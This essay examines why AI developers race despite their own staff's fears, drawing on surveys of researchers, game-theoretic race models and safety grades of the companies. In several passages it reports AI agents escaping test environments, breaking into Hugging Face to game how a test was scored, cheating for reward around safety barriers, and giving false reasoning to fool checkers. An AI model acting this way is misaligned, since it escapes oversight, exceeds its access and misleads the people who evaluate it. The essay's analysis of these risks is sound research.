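# Organisational misalignment: why institutions respond poorly to AI risks their own members recognise

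## What organisational misalignment means

Organisational misalignment occurs when an organisation acts against goals or beliefs that many of its members hold, or against its own stated mission. The term is borrowed from AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI systems they use internally, defines misalignment as a situation in which an AI system's goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviate from what its developers intended. A company or a ministry can similarly drift from what its founders, staff or voters intended, but it is made up of people who can see what it is doing and object.

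The idea matters for AI because some of the people who build the technology also warn about it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that continues to build AI. He has been among the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown, and said on the day of a White House meeting in September 2026 that the technology has "very real risks", according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

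Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Six executives signed a voluntary safety accord on frontier models with President Trump at that same meeting, and their companies make up a rough list of the leading American developers. They came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (which now belongs to SpaceX) and the chip designer Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The gravest danger that people in the field discuss is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the January 2026 document on how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes control as the ability to adjust, correct, retrain or shut down the system. Recent incidents are much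 milder, and the developers could still switch the models off. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have reported similar escapes from testing.

### Three standards for calling a response irrational

People who call an organisation's response to AI risks its members recognise irrational may be judging it by different standards. The mission standard is whether the response fits the organisation's publicly stated purpose. The members' standard is whether it fits what the people inside believe and want. The welfare standard is whether it is good for everyone it affects, including people who have no say in it.

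*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives a deliberately crude example of how far a company's choices can diverge from what its employees want. An AI company must either take a 10% chance of destroying the world, with nothing happening otherwise, or accept the certain loss of 20% of its market share. For a company that cared only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, because it loses everything either way. A 10% chance of losing everything is a smaller expected loss than a certain loss of a fifth. So the company gambles, even if every employee would rather give up the market share, and its choice fails both the members' standard and the welfare standard.

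In the same example, suppose instead that people's estimates of the danger vary widely around the true 10%, and that the company hires only those whose estimates are low enough to make the gamble look acceptable. Every employee now sincerely supports the gamble, so it meets the members' standard, but it is exactly as bad for the world as before. Nobody has to plan this, since people who share a company's outlook may be easier to recruit. The essay uses these mechanisms to prove that such a company is possible, and leaves open how much they explain about real ones.

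Anthropic's strategy is a harder case. Its stated mission is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. It believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet builds it anyway. Anthropic calls this a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. The choice is defensible by the mission standard as long as that premise holds. It also meets the members' standard for anyone who joined because the bet persuaded them. It is harder to defend by the welfare standard. If each cautious developer enters the field because the others are already in it, the public may end up with more developers and a faster race than anyone wanted. Anthropic concedes part of this when it writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution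 and less commercial pressure. Whether the bet fails the welfare standard depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

Staff at any AI company can reason this way. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* finds it worrying that staff at so many different AI companies each think their own employer would use its power better than whoever would replace it. They cannot all be right. Another commenter, who works at OpenAI, guesses that the vast majority of colleagues there do not consider extinction from AI a serious prospect. If so, OpenAI might be reckless to press ahead, but it would not be at odds with most of its staff. A charge of organisational misalignment therefore needs evidence of what the members think, not just a frightening decision.

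Organisational misalignment also occurs outside AI. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, marketed the drug as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit their planned warnings to doctors. O'Reilly uses the case in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* to argue that corporations already resist oversight much as people fear a superintelligent AI would.

### Two developers, two games

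Some bad outcomes can occur without a bad employer or biased hiring. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain how. In the example below, two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to be careful or fast. Each cell in the tables gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better. The numbers are invented, whereas those in formal race models are derived from assumptions about speed and risk.

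Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Stag hunt:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A fast** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by going fast whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 instead of 3; if B is fast, A gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both were careful. Both going fast is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can therefore be stable even when it is bad for everyone in it.

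The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Its payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that a developer that goes fast while its rival is careful gets 2 instead of 4. This makes mutual care an equilibrium, because a developer facing a careful rival would get 2 instead of 3 by speeding up. Mutual haste is still an equilibrium, and which one the developers reach depends on how much they trust each other. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, then care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average. Going fast is worth 2 whatever B does, so care is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half.

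In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 2 + 2*p* for going fast and 1 + 2*p* for taking care, so going fast is better by exactly 1 at every level of trust. Reassurance can lead two developers to take care in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change, for instance through a penalty of more than 1 for going fast.

Which table describes real AI developers depends on what they think a lone winner gets. An executive who expects the fastest company to take the market and keep its AI under control would put the lone winner's payoff at 4, while one who expects a rushed system to escape control would put it at 2 or far lower. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore also disagree about which game the industry is playing.

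Both tables leave out everyone who is not a developer. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever acts. Suppose each fast developer also imposes a loss of 3 on the public. Two fast developers then gain 4 between them while the public loses 6. After the September accord, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that race dynamics drive unsafe decisions at the frontier developers, and KIOS quotes him as saying that the American people bear the costs. Externalities and dilemmas are separate problems, since two developers might be happy to go fast together, with no dilemma between them, and still harm everyone else. Neither problem requires malice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI little by little, points out that AI companies have an incentive to oppose some regulation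 for the sake of future profits, and that states compete over AI for the economic and strategic benefits they expect.

### "Meditations on Moloch"

The best-known popular account of such traps is *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), a Slate Star Codex blog post in which Alexander asks who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for a civilisation that devours its people. Alexander uses the name because treating the system as a person makes it easier to notice that no one is in charge.

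The essay's purest case is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens, including the leaders, hate this, but they obey because each expects the others to enforce the rules, so the system needs no dictator.

Alexander then gives fourteen examples that are closer to real life. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake and each earns $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each makes $700. Then one farmer switches the filter off, saves $300, loses $1 to the dirtier water and makes $999, while the neighbours drop to $699. The neighbours notice and one by one do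 the same, until all the farms are polluting again and nobody earns anything. In another example, rats settle an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Once the population reaches the limit of what the island can feed, rats that give up art to forage survive slightly more often, and after some generations no rat makes art.

Alexander calls the common pattern a multipolar trap, in which competition among several parties forces each to give up something they all value. One party finds a way to gain a competitive edge by sacrificing it, and the others must do the same or lose. In the end, their relative positions are roughly what they were before, but the thing they valued is gone. The trap is called a race to the bottom when standards fall step by step because each party matches the least careful one.

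These examples share a name, but they are not all the same kind of problem. The fish farms are a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, in which each farmer gains by polluting even if nobody else does. The country of electric shocks is closer to a stag hunt, because if everyone stopped on the same day, nobody would have a reason to start again. Alexander's example from science is also like this. No researcher wants to be the only one to adopt stricter statistics that yield fewer striking findings, but each would switch if the whole field did. A credible common date might be enough for the scientists, but the fish farmers need somebody to check the filters.

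Alexander also asks why the world is not already much worse, and names four forces that hold the traps back.

- Excess resources relax the competition for a while. A dead whale on the sea floor feeds its finders lavishly until other animals arrive.
- Physical limits put a floor under cruelty, since people who neither eat nor sleep do little work.
- Competition often rewards serving people. A coffee grower who sells foul coffee loses customers, and one who pays too little loses workers.
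- Coordination changes the incentives themselves, through agreements and some means of enforcing them. Governments do this with laws, schools with rules against cheating, and groups of friends with the threat of shunning.

Alexander argues that technology wears down most of these limits on competition. Machines do not need sleep, and a grower with robots no longer has to attract workers. His final hope is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all further competition. That makes the essay an awkward guide to restraint, because its remedy is the technology that frontier developers are now competing to build.

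### How selfish do the players have to be?

The obvious objection is that Alexander's players care about almost nobody but themselves. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards ask whether this view of human nature ignores the work of the anthropologist Joe Henrich and the economist Robert Frank on why people cooperate. Critics have gone further and argued that cooperation would win if people were only 95% selfish instead of entirely so. There is some good evidence for their view. Real prisoners often cooperate when experimenters put the dilemma to them, and most dealings in life repeat, so a cheat suffers for it later. In the country of electric shocks, somebody would eventually tell their family that the rules are mad, the family would not kill them, and the news would spread. The fish farmers could sign a contract that binds only if all thousand sign, with a court to fine anyone who breaks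 it.

The numbers in the fish farm example are less encouraging. A farmer who switches off the filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $999 between them. To keep the filter running out of kindness alone, the farmer has to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents. A farmer who values it at 5 cents counts the neighbours' losses as only about $50, less than the $299 gain, and switches the filter off. The dinner-table revolt is fragile as well. If each conversation carries a 1% risk of reaching an informer, the chance of getting through a hundred of them safely is about 37%. The contract works because a court enforces it, and that is coordination, the remedy Alexander had already listed. On coordination, the critics disagree with Alexander mostly about how often people will manage it.

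Concern for strangers gives a developer reason to hold back only if holding back makes them safer. This limits the critics' argument even for catastrophic risk, where it looks strongest because the interests of several billion strangers should outweigh the developer's own even if it gives each of them a tiny weight. A developer convinced that its rivals will press on regardless can care deeply about everyone and still go fast, hoping to build a safer system first. This is close to the bet Anthropic describes. Even unselfish people can end up racing in this way if they distrust one another.

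Another weakness is the assumption of relentless competition. Real companies often earn more than they need to survive, and can spend part of the surplus on things that do not help them win. The most extreme version of the assumption is the Malthusian trap of the rats, in which population always grows until everyone lives at the edge of hunger. According to *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began and never stalled, so the point at which the trap finally closes was too far off to matter much. Within single regions, though, the same post finds that population did press on resources in something like the way Malthus described, and that farming societies displaced sparser populations, often violently. A trap may therefore ruin particular peoples long before it closes on the world as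 a whole.

The Moloch idea largely leaves out what happens inside an organisation. Each fish farm has one owner and each developer in the tables makes one choice, as if a company with thousands of employees decided things the way one person does. The blogger Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, treats Alexander's fourteen traps as background to a longer series on what he calls immoral mazes. The company that would rather risk the world than lose a fifth of its market needs an internal explanation, because no rival forces it to gamble in that example. It gambles because of whom it hired, whom it dismissed, and which of its teams never shared what they knew.

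## What insiders believe and what their organisations do

Most AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously but do not expect it. The longest-running evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six of the field's main conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. As Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) points out, the answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026.

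AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered that question or either of two variants, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median had been 5% in 2023, but opinion moved less than that doubling suggests. People tend to answer these questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of them give at least 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 47% did so in 2023, when the mean was already 16.2%. Other respondents that year answered a question only about catastrophe from human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, although a catastrophe from that one cause cannot be likelier than an AI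 catastrophe from any cause.

Most of these researchers took the danger seriously but did not want to slow down. In 2023, 68% thought that machines better and cheaper than people at every task would more likely turn out well than badly, and nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one, but 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. A developer that neglects safety research is therefore defying its profession, which is not obviously true of one that presses ahead.

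Nine in ten invitations went unanswered, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In the most extreme case, where everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, the 51% falls to about 4% of the people invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt a bias that large, at least for 2023, when the response rate was 15%. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried.

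Someone can put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. This may explain why a University College London survey seems to contradict the findings above. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and only about 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, while nearly 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Similarly, when the 2023 AI Impacts survey ranked eleven scenarios by how much concern they deserved, catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals came only seventh. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts.

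### What staff at the developers say

Neither survey is a good guide to opinion inside the frontier developers. AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications in six venues, where these companies publish less and less, so their staff are probably under-represented. The remaining evidence is what individuals choose to say in public.

Evan Hubinger, who works on preventing AI misalignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade was above 10% (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). His claim is stronger than the survey median, which had no deadline and also covered disempowerment that people would survive. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI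 researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number that month but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists older estimates ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, with Dario Amodei at 10–25%. Some estimates are for extinction and others are for permanent disempowerment, so they are not strictly comparable.

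Such statements, however many there are, cannot show what share of staff agrees. Nanda's estimate comes from a series of filmed interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which had published 12 of its 22 recordings when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described them. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are over-represented. The only interviewee from Anthropic had already left the company. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss in the series, but the interviews cannot show how many of his colleagues would agree.

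Self-selection can shift survey results considerably. Researchers asked the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked in its 2023 survey. The median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys.

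Some people inside government are worried too. Starting in April 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people with experience of national security and AI policy. Nearly half had worked in the defence department and about a third in the president's executive office, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level at which they would push for action. This is more informative than a probability alone because it reflects each respondent's view of how much risk is too much. Like many surveys, this one may overrepresent people who care about the subject, since they are more likely to answer its 70 questions.

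### The dispute over unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest models they had built. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. According to Infobae, some staff think the problem is fixable, some would keep future frontier models for internal use, and some would stop training new ones.

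Their technical worries concern training and oversight. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and the sources said that more capable models get better at cheating for the reward, even when that means getting around safety barriers. Researchers had also relied on reading models' step-by-step reasoning, but the most advanced systems now show less of it and sometimes produce false reasoning that satisfies whoever is checking. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher who told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

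Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training. This is a fair objection to building models without releasing them, but it also strengthens the case of staff who want training to stop. The spokesperson added that Anthropic can slow down or hold a model back even to its own disadvantage, and mentioned delays to the early training of a recent model. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. OpenAI had already written on 18 November that it was holding back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

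These companies are not ignoring the danger, and neither denies the dispute in its replies to Infobae and IBTimes UK. It is unclear how widespread the dispute is, because two dozen anonymous people are a small part of two large workforces, and reporters tend to hear more from those who are upset. But the account fits earlier reporting. In August a source told Axios that the labs' thinking about safe scaling began to shift after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The nearest thing to a headcount is the July statement "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed. However, it asks for the means to slow AI down later, and someone who puts the risk at 1% could still sign it.

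### Grades for the developers

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is the most detailed independent grading of what companies do. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents and companies' questionnaire answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. The existential safety column below covers companies' preparations for keeping very advanced AI under control.

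| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

A safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Every company scored higher for its framework than for existential safety, except those that failed both. Companies evidently find it easier to write a policy than to produce a convincing plan for control. The reviewers complain that the frameworks often lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and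 Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral took the last four places and did not answer the questionnaire, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Their low marks may partly reflect that lack of response. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach, which is to publish models that anyone can download and modify. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is a serious finding but does not prove that none exists.

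The panel is also not neutral about the danger. It includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, two of the best-known academics who warn about loss of control. A D+ for existential safety means little to someone who thinks loss of control is unrealistic. The ranking is more reliable than the grades, since a strict panel would mark everyone down. The grades also predate the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's autumn pause.

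A more direct measure would be the share of staff and computing power that each company devotes to safety, but developers do not seem to publish comparable figures. Another approach is to test the products. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a tracker found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with openly downloadable models doing worst. Differences this large would be surprising if every company faced the same pressures and responded to them in the same way.

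### The case that insiders overrate the danger

An organisation that does not act on its members' fears may be right. The best-known argument for this is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread. After a capability is invented, people have to build products around it and organisations have to change how they work, and both happen slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. On this view, even very rapid progress in the laboratory leaves society time to notice problems and correct them.

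Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power. They argue that a system gets control over something important only if people give it that control, and that people will normally want to see it work reliably on less important things first. A system that wildly misreads its instructions should fail at that stage. People can also limit its access, monitor it and install fail-safes, as they do with other hazardous technology, without first working out how to give it perfect goals.

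The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts a different step, that AI will improve itself faster and faster. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, but argues that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The systems he cites date from 2025, and AI has since become much more capable. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* mentions that an unreleased Claude model has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less affected by such results because it concerns how AI comes into use.

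There are good reasons to distrust the insiders' numbers too. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks. In 2022, superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, gave AI a median 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts. The format of a question can matter even more. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered with odds of "1 in X".

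Still, a bad measurement of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small. With about 8 billion people alive, even the superforecasters' 0.38% means an expected loss of about 30 million lives. A measure that removed a tenth of the danger would save 3 million on average, which would justify a good deal of delay and expense. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and costly restrictions on a technology that might also cure diseases become much harder to defend. An institution can therefore reject the insiders' 10% and still have strong reason to act if it thinks the figure is ten or a hundred times too high, but not if it thinks the figure is a hundred thousand times too high.

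The Hugging Face break-in is a partial test of the argument about control. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around it. Nobody had entrusted these agents with anything important, and they did their damage during testing, the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable systems to be identified.

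A defender of the essay can answer that the agents were trying to get a better test score, not power, and that tighter isolation would have stopped them. Both points are reasonable, but the second assumes that developers will apply ordinary precautions carefully, which the index's reviewers doubt. The sceptics' reassurance about the technology therefore depends on a fairly optimistic view of the organisations that build it.

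Not every company can use this defence, either. The index describes Mistral's leaders as consistently playing down frontier risk. If they are sincere, Mistral's F for existential safety at least matches what they believe, and the complaint against them is that they are mistaken. Anthropic's D+ is harder to reconcile with its chief executive's beliefs, because he has put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%.

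## How competition pushes developers to move faster

Developers who fear AI and build it anyway usually argue that slowing down alone would only hand their lead to a rival. This could explain why Anthropic keeps building AI despite its chief executive's estimates, but only if moving faster brings a worthwhile advantage and slowing down alone would achieve little. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models to find out when those conditions hold, and have run experiments in which people and language models compete in simplified races.

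### Close races and thin safety margins

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

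A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0 the team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the stronger one leads by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which makes winning worth about *s* − *d* to it. If it doesn't overtake, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking when *s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, so the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum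 of 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety level to about 0.1, which gives it an expected value of 0.1, but it gets the same value by standing aside (0.2 × 0.5). If the leader raised its safety level to 0.3, the runner-up could overtake at just under 0.2 and would prefer that to the 0.15 it gets by standing aside. The leader therefore cuts its precautions to a level it would never choose without a rival. A lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety. With the lead still at 0.1, halving the enmity would double the winner's safety level to 0.4.

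The number of teams and what they know also affect the chance of disaster. The table shows this chance when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

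In the top row, two equally ignorant teams each expect to win half the time. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. That gain is worth at most half a point, because losing is still worth half as much to the team as winning. The cut also adds a point of risk in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. This offsets the gain, so both teams stay completely safe. With five teams, the gain is the same, but each team would have won only a fifth of the time, so the added risk matters less to it and safety falls to 0.4.

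Knowledge usually makes things worse because teams can see when a shortcut would help them. But when enmity is low, as in the table, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters much more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and they rarely win against many competitors.

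The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to what a rival does. That is a serious limitation, because real developers watch each other for years.

### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady pace slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

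Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on how its capability compares with its rival's and with the safety threshold. Two firms with equal capability race up to the threshold, then advance only as it rises. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they keep racing because waiting would no longer be worthwhile. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader decides how far to go before it stops and waits. Pacing is therefore easier to start early, before capability is far ahead of safety.

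Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold, and the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. The firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and the profits of two level firms grow by 5% a year if both race. If both pace, profits grow by 2.5% a year without danger, and the whole stream is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or 13.3 times the current year's profit. If both race, profits face a yearly hazard *h* of ending, so the stream is worth 1/(0.05 + *h*) times the current year's profit. The two values are equal when *h* is 0.025, so both firms would be better off pacing together if the hazard is above 2.5% a year.

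Firms may still race. Suppose the 5% growth combines a 10% gain from a firm's own progress with a 5% loss from its rival's. A firm that drops to half speed alone loses 5 percentage points of growth a year, but only 2.5 if its rival slows down too. The hazard depends on the most advanced system, so only the leader can reduce it by slowing down alone. Against a rival that always races, even the leader will slow down only if the hazard is above 5%.

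| Yearly hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 13.3 | Racing |
| 4% | 11.1 | 13.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 9.1 | 13.3 | Pacing |

The middle row is a trap like the stag hunt, in which both firms want to slow down but neither wants to be the only one. In the top row, racing is more profitable, so there is no trap from the firms' point of view. But a hazard that is low for a firm can be very high for everyone else. At 2% a year, which is still in the racing region, the chance of disaster over twenty years is 33%. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10%, if spread evenly over twenty years of racing, comes to about 0.5% a year. Racing would be rational for two firms that accepted that estimate and cared only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted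 some of society's losses.

Faster safety research also helps. If the threshold rose at 80% of top speed instead of 50%, developers would lose less by slowing down, and the two cut-offs would fall from 2.5% and 5% to 1% and 2%.

Visibility matters because companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm that has promised to pace can sprint in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out. With the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a delay between development and discovery of about 11 years if the hazard is 4%, about 3 years if it is 3%, but only half a year if it is 2.6%. These delays are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If everything happened ten times as fast, the 3 years would become 3 to 4 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest, as one remedy, an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's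 inside an AI company, who could tell rivals how far the firm's internal work has got.

This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where information usually raises the danger. The two models differ in how teams can use the information. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is just before making a single, final choice, so they can use it only to decide whether cutting corners would win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is keeping to its pace and can speed up in reply, which removes much of the reward for secretly racing ahead. Publishing information about developers' capabilities could therefore do harm if rivals have no means of responding. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for large AI developers that expect to compete for years, except perhaps near the end of a race, when a lead of a few months might decide the outcome.

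### More companies, and a prize for the fastest

The number of competing companies also affects how much they prioritise speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. It finds that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

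They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm will suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win. This could also explain why some executives ask for regulation while they invest billions in the race. A rule that binds everyone would free their firms from a race that none of them can profitably leave on its own. In a market with few firms, giving each one more to spend can reduce the risk, because it can then afford both speed and safety, so the policy lessons do not all favour restricting resources.

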